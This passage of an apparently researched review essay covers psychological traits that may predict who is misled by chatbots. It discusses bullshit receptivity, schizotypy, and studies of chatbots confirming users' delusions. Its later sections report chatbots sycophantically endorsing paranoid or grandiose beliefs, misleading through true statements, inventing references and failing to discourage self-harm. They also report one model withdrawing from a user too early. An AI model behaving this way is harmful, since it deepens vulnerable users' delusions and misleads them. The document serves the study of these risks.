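In *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, Dalton (2016) objected that a random sentence can give a reader real insight. Dalton's friend, who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade, found "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" interesting and still enjoyed it after learning that a computer had written it. Dalton explains that in Buddhism, "phenomena" include passing thoughts and emotions, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. Zen teachers have long used seemingly nonsensical riddles to prompt reflection. On this view, a high bullshit receptivity score may reflect a contemplative way of reading.

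In *It's still bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) replied that a statement is bullshit because of how it was produced, regardless of whether readers find meaning in it. They also reasoned that if thoughtful people are better at finding meaning in these sentences, better reasoners should rate them higher, especially the ones that are easiest to interpret. To test this, they compared the five sentences with the highest average ratings in their second study to the five with the lowest. Better reasoners gave lower ratings to both sets, and the correlation was stronger for the highest-rated set (−0.36) than for the lowest-rated (−0.23).

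If bullshit depends only on how someone produced it, a random sentence can be both bullshit and insightful, so the definition can't show that a high rating is a mistake. The data are a better answer because they make it unlikely that high scorers are generally the more skilful readers, though some, like Dalton's friend, may be.

A high bullshit receptivity score may partly measure trust in researchers. People normally assume that anyone who shows them a sentence means something by it. The instructions in these studies encouraged that assumption by saying that the statements came from "relevant websites" and telling people to think about what each one might mean. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that participants may expect statements in a psychology study to have a meaning, and that scepticism about the source may protect people from bullshit. Such trust could still be relevant to AI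 if the same people give chatbots the benefit of the doubt.

### Fake news and conspiracy theories

Fake headlines are more like a misleading chatbot's claims than random sentences are, because they say something clear but false. In *Who falls for fake news?*, Pennycook and Rand surveyed 1,606 online workers in three studies. People more receptive to bullshit rated fake headlines as more accurate and were worse at telling them from real ones. The second result shows that they weren't just readier to believe news of any kind.

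In the first study, 402 people also rated how familiar they were with 30 names and topics, six of which the researchers had made up. This measured overclaiming, the tendency to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. Belief in fake news, bullshit receptivity, overclaiming and low cognitive reflection were all positively correlated, and each pair remained correlated when the researchers controlled for the other two. The first two studies included no separate intelligence test, so intelligence may explain part of the pattern.

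Pennycook and Rand suggest that these tendencies share a cause, which they call reflexive open-mindedness. This means accepting new information without stopping to think about it. Despite the similar name, it is strongly negatively correlated with actively open-minded thinking. The researchers also suggest that need for cognition has so little connection with receptivity because unreflective people may not reflect enough to notice that they are unreflective.

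The link between bullshit receptivity and belief in conspiracy theories is harder to interpret. Dolan (2018), in *Schizotypy and bullshit receptivity predict belief in conspiracy theories*, reports on one study that found it. But most studies ask about implausible theories, and *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* raises the possibility that people with weak reasoning skills agree with these theories because they agree with any bullshit, not because they think secret forces run the world. Conspiracy belief correlates equally with ratings of empty statements and of maxims, which is consistent with this possibility.

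### Scientific and corporate versions

If receptivity is a general trait, people who see depth in spiritual-sounding nonsense should also believe scientific-sounding nonsense. *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit* (Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar, 2020) tested this with 1,948 Americans. The researchers replaced the main words in real physical laws with random ones from a physics glossary, which produced phrases like "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". Participants rated how truthful each statement was.

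Receptivity to spiritual nonsense and receptivity to scientific nonsense correlated at 0.60, or about 0.68 after correcting for measurement error. A model with two related traits fitted the answers much better than a model with one. Faith in intuition, for example, was more closely linked to receptivity to spiritual nonsense (0.39) than to scientific nonsense (0.25). Evans and colleagues also cite a study by Čavojová and others that found a correlation of about 0.60 between the original scale and one with statements about health, relationships, economics and politics.

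The problem of mixing receptivity with discernment is worse in the scientific version. People who believed the fake laws also tended to believe the real ones (a correlation of 0.62), and the average ratings differed little (2.75 for fake laws and 3.01 for real ones). Most participants probably had no way of knowing which laws were real. Those who scored higher on a seven-question science quiz didn't believe the fake laws any less, though the quiz was easy, with questions such as whether the centre of the Earth is very hot.

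A habit of agreeing with any statement explained little of this. It correlated at only 0.16 to 0.18 with the two kinds of receptivity, and controlling for it barely changed the other results. It correlated more strongly with need for cognition (0.30), which supports the suspicion that wording affects studies of that trait.

The psychologist Shane Littrell made a corporate version of the bullshit receptivity test, which Chuniversiteit's *Corporate bullshit considered harmful* summarises. In the first of four studies, which had 1,018 participants in total, people rated the "business savvy" of ten computer-generated statements and ten real quotes from leaders of Fortune 500 companies. Many people couldn't tell the difference for six statements, and Littrell left these out of the analysis. People who were more receptive to corporate bullshit were also more receptive to the original kind, scored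 lower on fluid intelligence and actively open-minded thinking, and made worse decisions in work-related tests.

The versions therefore appear to measure a shared general tendency, but scores on each also depend on what a person knows and respects. A test of who believes a chatbot about physics should probably include scientific nonsense, and a test of who follows its spiritual advice should include the original items.

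### Whether language models produce bullshit

Several writers argue that chatbots are bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the kind they prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone but not truth, so the model is indifferent to truth by design.

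*Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses a "Bullshit Index" to measure this indifference in what models write. An honest speaker's claims match their beliefs and a consistent liar's claims contradict them, but a bullshitter's claims have little connection to their beliefs. The paper finds more indifference in models that have had this training. Those models also paltered more, which means they misled people with true statements.

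Raters who know the right answer will mark down a wrong one, and developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, rewarding only correct ones. The claim that training ignores truth is therefore too strong. Truth has the least influence on training where raters can't easily check an answer, which is also where users most need the chatbot to be right.

Another objection is that a program can't be indifferent to truth in the way a person can. Frankfurt's bullshitters pretend to inform people while trying to influence them, and a program without aims of its own couldn't pretend. *Machine Bullshit* partly answers this objection by citing a distinction between "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's motives, and "soft" bullshit, which involves only indifference to truth. A program without motives could still produce soft bullshit. The article goes further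 and treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

The definition also doesn't cover everything a chatbot writes. As *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out, people don't expect an apology to track the truth the way an assertion should. A chatbot that writes "I'm sorry" is therefore not bullshitting in Frankfurt's exact sense, though philosophers could broaden the definition to include empty apologies.

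The philosopher G. A. Cohen's definition of bullshit is more useful for research on susceptibility than Frankfurt's, because it depends on what a text contains, not on its author's state of mind. Cohen defines bullshit as unclear text that nobody could make clear. The sentences in the receptivity scale are bullshit by both definitions, but most misleading chatbot output could be bullshit only by Frankfurt's. For example, *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* reports that three versions of ChatGPT, when asked for the standard academic references on a technical topic, supplied plausible but untrue ones. These references don't meet Cohen's definition, because the claim that a particular article exists is clear even when it's false.

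### From empty sentences to AI arguments

That difference makes it doubtful that the scale can predict who believes a persuasive chatbot. A careful reader can reject "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" by asking what it means. Asking that doesn't help with an invented reference, because its meaning is clear. Chatbots also support their claims with reasons and answer objections, which may persuade people who would never fall for empty sentences. Much of what chatbots say is also true, unlike the empty sentences.

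People who readily accept what they read should also readily accept what a chatbot writes, whether or not the chatbot is honest. The fake news results support this, since receptivity predicted belief in claims that were clear but false. People who cannot recognise empty language should be more susceptible mainly when a chatbot writes vaguely, as in a horoscope, a mission statement or the mystical passages of some delusional conversations.

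Vague language is especially effective when it seems personal. In an experiment that Pennycook and colleagues describe, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student the same 13 vague statements from an astrology book, presented as individual results of a personality test. All the students accepted at least eight statements as accurate and rated the test as good or perfect. A chatbot that tells users what their messages reveal about them could have the same effect, and people who are receptive to bullshit may be more easily impressed.

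The closest existing data come from the reasoning experiments of Jones and colleagues, whose participants rated 30 statements about themselves after arguing with an AI. That questionnaire can't replace a test in which people judge empty sentences, because the people least able to spot pseudo-profound nonsense often believe they are better at it than others (Dolan, 2025, *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits*).

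In a direct test, participants would rate empty statements and maxims a few weeks before the experiment. Researchers would then randomly assign them to a chatbot that argued for a true claim or a false one, using either specific evidence or vague, impressive language. A comparison group would discuss something unrelated. The analysis for each chatbot would include the two ratings separately:

later belief = b0 + b1(treatment) + b2(empty) + b3(maxims) + b4(treatment × empty) + b5(treatment × maxims) + b6(earlier belief)

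If people who find most statements profound are easier to persuade, higher ratings of both empty statements (b4) and maxims (b5) will predict more persuasion, so both coefficients will be positive. If the problem is an inability to tell empty statements from meaningful ones, b4 will be positive and b5 negative, because the people persuaded most will be those who rate empty statements highly compared with maxims. A study that used only the receptivity score couldn't distinguish these explanations.

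The two ratings correlated at 0.43 in the fourth study of Pennycook and colleagues, so a trial that included both would need only about 1.2 times as many people to estimate b4 as precisely as if the ratings were unrelated. As in a trial of rationality, the researchers would also have to account for intelligence, especially verbal intelligence. If receptivity predicted persuasion only by the vague chatbots, it would be of little use for predicting who is susceptible to the most persuasive chatbots so far, which rely on many specific claims.

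## Schizotypy: unusual beliefs and experiences in the general population

People high in schizotypy, a range of traits that resemble mild features of schizophrenia, are more likely to believe conspiracy theories. This link is stronger than those for bullshit receptivity, cognitive reflection and need for cognition. But schizotypy questionnaires include questions about some of the beliefs they are supposed to predict. They also combine traits that could have opposite effects on how people respond to a chatbot.

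### Three dimensions

*A brief questionnaire measure of multidimensional schizotypy predicts interview-rated symptoms and impairment* explains that most researchers divide schizotypy into positive, negative and disorganised dimensions. "Positive" means the presence of something most people lack, and "negative" means the absence of something most people have. The examples paraphrase statements from Adrian Raine's Schizotypal Personality Questionnaire.

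| Dimension | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Odd beliefs, unusual perceptions, suspiciousness | Having had experiences with the supernatural |
| Negative | Weak emotions, little pleasure or interest in others | Having little interest in getting to know people |
| Disorganised | Confused thinking, speech and behaviour | Being hard for other people to understand |

Raine's questionnaire has 74 yes-or-no items in nine subscales. According to *Analysis of Task Demand Effects on Visual and Auditory Mismatch Negativity*, the suspiciousness subscale counts towards both the positive and the negative dimension.

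Other questionnaires cover only part of the positive dimension. The Peters Delusions Inventory covers 21 delusion-like experiences, with questions such as "Do you ever feel as if there is a conspiracy against you?" Researchers call people with high scores delusion-prone. Paranoia scales include statements such as "I was sure someone wanted to hurt me".

A high schizotypy score is not a diagnosis. Clinicians diagnose schizotypal personality disorder when a lasting pattern of such traits causes serious distress or difficulty. Schizophrenia is a psychotic disorder, with symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations. Clinicians describe people as at clinical high risk when they have mild or brief psychotic symptoms that may develop into psychosis.

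*Psychosis and Schizophrenia-Spectrum Personality Disorders Require Early Detection on Different Symptom Dimensions* presents schizotypy as neither an illness in itself nor the same as a liability to schizophrenia. It says the clinical conditions appear when someone is high on several dimensions at once. *Cortical and Subcortical Neuroanatomical Signatures of Schizotypy in 3,004 Individuals* notes that schizotypy scores have nevertheless helped predict who later develops psychosis, both among people at clinical high risk and in the general population.

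### Continuum or category

Psychologists disagree about whether everyone has some degree of schizotypy or only a distinct minority does. *Genetics, Cognition, and Neurobiology of Schizotypal Personality* describes both positions. The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that a single gene causes a defect of the nervous system in about 10% of people. He believed that most of these people develop a schizotypal personality, which he saw as a mild expression of schizophrenia. Hans Eysenck and Gordon Claridge argued instead that schizotypy is an ordinary personality trait that varies smoothly across the population, with schizophrenia at its extreme.

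Some supporters of the continuum view don't regard even very high schizotypy as an illness. They think psychosis develops only when something else goes wrong, which happens to only some highly schizotypal people.

Researchers have tried to determine whether schizotypy is a continuum or a distinct category using taxometric methods, which look for signs of a hidden category in people's scores. The results conflict, and *The Duality of Schizotypy* suggests that the choice of questionnaire may be partly responsible. If the items describe rare symptoms such as hearing voices, most people will score zero and a few will score high, which looks like two groups. Milder items, such as those about superstitions, spread people out more evenly. The article reports evidence for both positions, with stronger signs of a category for negative schizotypy.

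The dispute affects how researchers should look for susceptibility to AI. The regression from the first section assumes that each additional point of a trait changes the effect of a conversation by the same amount. If Meehl was right, the effect might be the same for nine in ten people and quite different for the rest. Fitting a straight line would then underestimate the difference between the two groups and make small differences in schizotypy appear to matter within the larger group when they don't.

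### Four routes to a false belief

Suppose a woman sees the same white van outside her home on two mornings and concludes that someone is watching her. Psychologists have proposed several ways in which schizotypy could lead to a belief like this:

- She may see patterns in noise, and connect the van with a silent phone call the night before.
- She may decide on little evidence, after only two sightings.
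- She may give unusual weight to coincidence, so that an ordinary van feels important and meant for her. Psychologists call this aberrant salience.
- She may be suspicious of other people, and so think of surveillance before she thinks of a plumber.

A chatbot could make things better or worse at each of these points. It could suggest that the van belongs to a neighbour's builder, or ask what else she has noticed. Researchers have studied hasty decisions the most, because a simple laboratory task seems to measure them.

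### The beads task

In the beads task, people try to work out which of two jars a series of beads comes from. Moritz, Wille and colleagues used a filmed version in *On the multi-causal nature of jumping to conclusions in psychosis*. One jar held 85 yellow and 15 blue beads, and the other held the reverse. An experimenter chose a jar out of sight, then drew one bead at a time, showed it and put it back. After each bead, participants could decide on a jar or ask for another bead.

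A yellow bead is 85/15, or about 5.7, times as likely to come from the mainly yellow jar as from the other. Each yellow bead therefore multiplies the odds of that jar by 5.7, and each blue bead divides them by 5.7. The jars start out equally likely, so the first five beads in the experiment gave these probabilities:

| Beads drawn so far | Probability that the jar is mainly yellow |
|---|---|
| Yellow | 85% |
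| Yellow, yellow | 97% |
| Yellow, yellow, yellow | 99.5% |
| Yellow, yellow, yellow, blue | 97% |
| Yellow, yellow, yellow, blue, yellow | 99.5% |

Researchers usually say that people "jump to conclusions" if they decide after one or two beads. The label is harsh when someone is already 97% likely to be right and gains nothing by drawing more beads. In a harder version with a 60:40 mix, a person needs nine more beads of one colour than of the other to be 97% certain, so deciding after two beads is a much clearer sign of haste.

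Moritz and colleagues gave the task to 801 people from the general population. The 88 with high scores for feeling persecuted decided after an average of 2.4 beads, compared with 3.4 for the 668 with low scores. About 72% of the high scorers jumped to conclusions, but so did 51% of the low scorers.

Careless answers may explain part of this difference in jumping to conclusions. About 24% of participants rushed, skipped instructions, failed attention checks or made illogical choices, and inattentive and very fast responses were more common among people with high paranoia scores. The researchers then excluded people who had skipped instructions, failed the checks or rushed, and matched the groups on age, sex and education. The difference remained, but only 49 people were left in each group for the persecution scale and 33 in each for a related scale.

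Careless participants can create a correlation where none exists. Most people deny most delusion-like experiences, so someone who answers at random will appear unusually delusional. They will probably also stop the beads task early to finish sooner. Sulik, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Delusion-like beliefs and data quality*, found the classic links between reasoning biases and delusion-like beliefs in a sample of 1,002 people. When they removed 82 careless participants, many of the links became much weaker and some disappeared.

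A small share of careless participants can create a correlation between two measures. Suppose 8.2% of a sample is careless, and these people score 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others on the questionnaire and 1.5 lower on the number of beads. The correlation in the full sample will be about −0.14, even if the two measures are unrelated within each group.

The task's results replicate better in patients than in the general population. According to *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, a clear majority of more than 50 studies found that people with delusions or psychosis decide on limited evidence. However, *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* reports no significant difference on a version with fish instead of beads, where 53% of 300 patients and 41% of 51 healthy people jumped to conclusions. Because the healthy group was so small,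 the true difference could be anything from about −3 to 27 percentage points. The study also found no link between jumping to conclusions and how strongly patients held their delusions.

Among people without a psychotic disorder, findings disagree on whether those prone to delusions make hastier decisions than others. So and Kwok (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, found that 28 patients decided faster than healthy people, but 35 delusion-prone people were no faster than 32 others. On the easier version of the task, the delusion-prone group was less hasty. McLean, Balzan and Mattiske (2020), in *Jumping to conclusions in the less-delusion-prone*, cite a meta-analysis that found a small tendency for delusion-prone people to draw fewer beads before deciding. Their own, more reliable version of the task had given the opposite result.

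Analytic thinking, described in the section on dysrationalia, may matter more than delusion-proneness. In a large study (Ross, Pennycook and colleagues, 2016, *Analytic cognitive style, not delusional ideation, predicts data gathering*), analytic thinking predicted how many beads people drew, but delusion-like beliefs did not. Hasty decisions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason schizotypy is associated with false beliefs in the general population.

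### Conspiracy theories and fake news

The link between schizotypy and conspiracy belief is much better established. *The Conspiratorial Mind* (Bowes, Costello and Tasimi, 2023) combined 170 studies with a total of 158,473 participants and compared 52 traits and motives, so schizotypy can be compared directly with several traits from earlier sections.

| Trait | Correlation with conspiracy belief | Studies |
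|---|---|---|
| Delusion-proneness | 0.42 | 5 |
| Schizotypy (total score) | 0.38 | 12 |
| Unusual experiences | 0.35 | 12 |
| Paranoia | 0.34 | 17 |
| Bullshit receptivity | 0.26 | 8 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.25 | 6 |
| Detachment | 0.23 | 4 |
| Cognitive reflection | −0.17 | 23 |
| Intelligence | −0.16 | 22 |
| Need for cognition | −0.14 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.38 means that schizotypy accounts for about 14% of the variation in conspiracy belief, compared with about 3% for intelligence. The 12 schizotypy studies, with 5,592 participants, had widely varying results. The spread that Bowes and colleagues report implies that 90% of new studies would have true correlations between roughly 0 and 0.65. An earlier meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.30. Publication bias may also exaggerate some of these figures, since the correlation for paranoia was 0.36 in published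 studies and 0.21 in unpublished ones.

Positive schizotypy seems to account for most of the association. Delusion-proneness, unusual experiences and paranoia all belong to it, and each has a correlation of 0.34 or more. Detachment, the closest measure to negative schizotypy in the table, has a correlation of only 0.23. Even this correlation may partly reflect positive schizotypy, because the detachment scale covers suspiciousness as well as avoidance of intimacy.

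The negative and disorganised dimensions are also relevant. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* reports medium-sized correlations between a conspiracy mentality and every subscale of Raine's questionnaire. But the dimensions overlap, so a study would have to analyse them together to show whether these two add anything to what the positive dimension predicts.

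Delusion-prone people also believe more fake news. For *Belief in Fake News is Associated with Delusionality, Dogmatism, Religious Fundamentalism* (2018), Bronstein, Pennycook and colleagues asked 948 American online workers to rate the accuracy of 12 fake and 12 real headlines. Delusion-proneness had a correlation of 0.24 with belief in the fake headlines. Its correlation with belief in the real ones was only 0.06, which could be chance. More delusion-prone people were also slightly worse at telling real headlines from fake ones (a correlation of −0.14).

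Bronstein and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.23 between delusion-proneness and a general bias towards believing news. The bias score is the sum of a person's belief in fake and real headlines, so extra belief in fake headlines alone is enough to raise it. The correlation therefore does not show that delusion-prone people believed everything more readily. Careless clicking is not an obvious explanation, because it would have lowered the ratings of real headlines as well as raising those of fake ones.

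In a statistical model, less analytic and less actively open-minded thinking together accounted for 37% of the link between delusion-proneness and belief in fake news. The researchers measured everything at about the same time, so they can't tell whether people's thinking style came first. They measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which partly reflects intelligence, so intelligence may account for some of the 37%.

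### When the questionnaire contains the answer

Someone who answers yes to the question about "a conspiracy against you" has already reported a conspiracy belief, so a finding that delusion-proneness predicts belief in conspiracy theories is partly circular. The same is true when researchers use a questionnaire about the supernatural to predict paranormal belief.

The overlap isn't complete. The woman who thinks a van is watching her feels personally targeted, while someone who thinks governments hide evidence of aliens believes the whole public is being deceived, and a person can easily hold one belief without the other.

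Overlap between measures can still inflate correlations. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of earlier reviews, describes this problem in research on inflexible beliefs, where some studies measured inflexibility with items from an interview about delusions. The smaller correlation for fake news (0.24, against 0.42 for conspiracy theories) may be closer to the effect of delusion-proneness on unrelated false claims, because political headlines have less in common with the questionnaire. But the two correlations come from different samples and involve different kinds of claims, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of the overlap.

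Researchers can reduce the problem by leaving out the overlapping items and checking whether the correlation remains. In a persuasion experiment, they should also choose a claim that the questionnaire doesn't mention.

### Suspicion and odd beliefs in conversation with a chatbot

None of the persuasion trials described so far reports schizotypy as a moderator, and its components suggest opposite predictions. Suspicious people may distrust any chatbot, honest or not, like the participants in the conspiracy experiments who thought liberals had programmed the AI.

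Odd beliefs could make people welcome a chatbot's agreement more. If someone thinks that repeated numbers on clocks are personal messages, their friends have probably doubted it. A sycophantic chatbot that helps interpret the messages may be their first source of agreement. *Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, discusses such feedback loops between chatbots and mental health.

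A tendency to see human qualities in things could strengthen either reaction. People who think a chatbot has intentions may value its agreement more, or worry more about what those intentions are. Bowes and colleagues found that the tendency correlated with conspiracy belief at 0.40, though in only four studies.

A total schizotypy score could hide both effects. Suppose a chatbot's agreement raises people's confidence in a belief by 10 points on average, and the two traits have equal and opposite effects, with each measured in standard deviations:

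change in confidence = 10 − 3(suspiciousness) + 3(odd beliefs)

A person one standard deviation above average only on odd beliefs gains 13 points, and one equally high only on suspiciousness gains 7. But a score that adds the two traits together doesn't correlate with the change, so researchers who used it in a trial would wrongly conclude that schizotypy doesn't matter.

The formula may also be too simple for people who score high on both traits. They might distrust a chatbot until it agrees with something they already suspect, and then take its agreement as confirmation. To test this, a trial would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that agrees with them or one that disagrees, and include the interaction between the two traits in its analysis.

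## Psychosis risk and chatbots that confirm delusions

Psychosis risk is a raised likelihood of psychosis, judged by a symptom questionnaire or clinical interview. People at higher risk use chatbots more intensively than others, and many chatbots confirm delusions in tests. It is much less certain that this confirmation makes delusions worse. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Journalists call delusions that develop during heavy chatbot use "AI psychosis", but this is not an established diagnosis.

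### The proposed feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues argue that a user and a chatbot can each make the other's messages more delusional. They call this a technological *folie à deux*, after a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Suppose a man's colleagues go to lunch without him, and he asks a chatbot whether they are trying to exclude him. The loop has four steps:

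1. The man offers an unusual belief, that his colleagues left him out on purpose.
2. The chatbot accepts the belief and adds to it, perhaps by suggesting that they feel threatened by him. Its training rewarded agreeable answers, and it has no information about the lunch except his message.
3. He becomes more convinced, because a confident and apparently knowledgeable outsider has agreed with him.
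4. His next message starts from the stronger belief. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation, so it now has a more paranoid text to continue.

He may also stop talking to friends, who could have told him that the lunch was a last-minute plan. In a 2026 review in The Lancet Psychiatry, Hamilton Morrin and others discuss the mechanisms of what they call "delusion co-creation". In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026), Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues propose a similar process, in which facts the chatbot has invented also contribute to the delusion.

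Dohnány and colleagues expect people with psychosis to be more vulnerable because they tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence and are more often isolated. The evidence for hasty conclusions is weak among people without a psychotic disorder (see the previous section), so isolation may matter more for them.

A user and a chatbot can each raise the paranoia in the other's messages without it growing indefinitely. Suppose each extra point of paranoia in a user's message adds 0.5 points to the reply, and each extra point in the reply adds 0.4 to the user's next message. One extra point then comes back as 0.2, and after another round as 0.04, so the total never exceeds 1.25. If each point came back as 1.2, the amount returned would grow sixfold in ten rounds. Small differences between people could have large consequences when the amount returned is close to 1, because the total levels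 off at 10 if each point comes back as 0.9 but keeps growing if it comes back as 1.1.

Researchers would need evidence of three things to show that the loop operates: that chatbots confirm delusions, that confirmation raises conviction more than a neutral reply would, and that stronger conviction brings further confirmation. The effect on conviction is the hardest to establish because it would be unethical to randomly assign people with delusions to a chatbot that agreed with them.

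### Simulations and real conversations

Dohnány and colleagues simulated a feedback loop of paranoia between a user and a chatbot in 300 short conversations, each starting with the same question about lunch. GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot, and also rated the paranoia in each message. An extra point of paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted 0.37 points more in the user's next message, and an extra point in the user's message predicted 0.52 points more in the chatbot's reply.

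The product of these figures is only 0.19, so the effect of the two links alone would soon die out. The simulated paranoia could still grow if each speaker also tended to continue as it had before. The researchers had instructed the model to play users with various paranoid beliefs and chatbots with various styles of reply, so the simulation shows that text can escalate in this way but doesn't show that people do.

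Real conversations are better evidence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots. Ten had mostly used GPT-4o and one GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), nine of the logs included new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, nine included discussions of whether the AI was sentient, and three showed that the user felt watched.

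A language model labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much earlier delusional messages raised the odds of later ones. The table converts their average estimates into multiples of the odds. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a message's influence to fall by half.

| Influence | Average multiple of the odds | Half-life in turns |
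|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| User on chatbot | 1.3 | 0.5 |

A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the conversations much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. Users' delusional messages affected the chatbots' replies strongly but briefly. The chatbots' own earlier messages had the largest influence on average. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it, which suggests that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover from a bad reply as well as whether it avoids one.

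The order of messages can't rule out a common cause. If someone stops sleeping and spends a week on a theory of faster-than-light travel, most messages on both sides will be about the theory, so each will predict the next even if the chatbot's agreement has no effect. The labels also record what people wrote, not how convinced they were. And because all 19 people had become delusional, the logs can't be used to estimate how often chatbot users become delusional or who is most at risk.

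*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language escalated much less when the researchers adjusted the AI's replies based on a running score of such language in the user's messages. If this works with real patients, a chatbot could interrupt the escalation without needing a diagnosis of the user.

### How chatbots reply to signs of psychosis

The evidence that chatbots confirm delusions is the strongest, because researchers can test it without involving patients. Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages showing signs of psychosis, such as suspiciousness or grandiosity, and 79 similar but ordinary ones. They sent them all to GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT, and two clinicians rated the 474 replies. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for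 the psychotic messages as for the ordinary ones with the free version, and nine times as high with GPT-5 Auto.

These ratios are large partly because chatbots rarely reply badly to ordinary messages. If clinicians marked down 2% of the replies to ordinary messages, an odds ratio of 43 would mean they marked down 47% of the replies to psychotic ones, and an odds ratio of nine would mean 16%. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* points out that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor. They may therefore depend on the free version, which performed worse than GPT-5.

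Single-message tests are poorly suited to studying how chatbots reinforce delusions over many turns. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusion over days or weeks, and argues for measuring the whole course of a conversation. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early attempt to do this, simulated users whose delusions grew from one message to the next. Chatbots in that study were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user only hinted at, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*.

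In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in late 2025. The script followed a stressed, isolated and sleep-deprived man from mild odd experiences to psychotic ideas, some of them about the AI itself. Four trained psychology students rated each reply.

| Models | First treated the problem as clinical | Days on which they advised a break from the chatbot |
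|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | Days 3 to 6 | 23 to 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5; GPT-4o; Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4; DeepSeek-V3; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | 0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded earliest, but Sterna and colleagues criticise it for treating mild experiences as an illness too soon and then withdrawing. Many people have such experiences without becoming psychotic, and a user whom a chatbot sends away on day 3 may open another one. The GPT-5.1 models made the opposite mistake, because they recognised the crisis but continued to offer themselves as the man's helper. Each model had only one conversation, so chance may have affected its result.

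Newer models do better on real conversations, though unevenly. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. Each model was given the conversation up to one of the user's messages, and GPT-5.1 judged its reply.

| Source of the replies | Rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|
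| Original conversations (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The original rate of 86.2% is a misleading baseline because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again, its rate was 50.3%, and the drop from there to 15.6% is a better measure of OpenAI's improvement. A model with a low rate can still be unsafe. The small model Qwen3.5-9B rarely joined in with delusions, but it discouraged violence or self-harm in only 5.0% of the relevant cases, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

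Long conversations made the replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behaviour when given more of the conversation. Short tests therefore probably underestimate the risk to the heaviest users.

Both studies fixed the user's messages in advance, whatever the model replied. The tests can compare chatbots, but they can't measure how the replies affect a person's conviction. They also don't cover models released since the summer of 2026.

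### A survey of young adults at risk

People at risk of psychosis seem to have more conversations in which the loop could start. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, with 952 responses analysed. The survey wasn't limited to any one chatbot.

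Participants completed the brief version of the Prodromal Questionnaire, which asks about 21 possible early symptoms of psychosis and how distressing each one is. A distress score of 20 or more counted as elevated risk, not a diagnosis, and 28% of participants reached it. Dohnány and colleagues put the share of people who ever experience psychosis at about 3%, so most of those with high scores will never experience it. All rows of the table except the first include only people who had used generative AI.

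| | Low risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had ever used generative AI | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.2 (could be chance) |
| Used it several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 |
| Started six or more conversations a day | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 |
| Usually spent over 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (could be chance) |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% | 3.08 |
| AI helped them understand secret messages meant only for them | 6.9% | 24.1% | 4.25 |
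| AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them | 3.1% | 17.0% | 6.32 |

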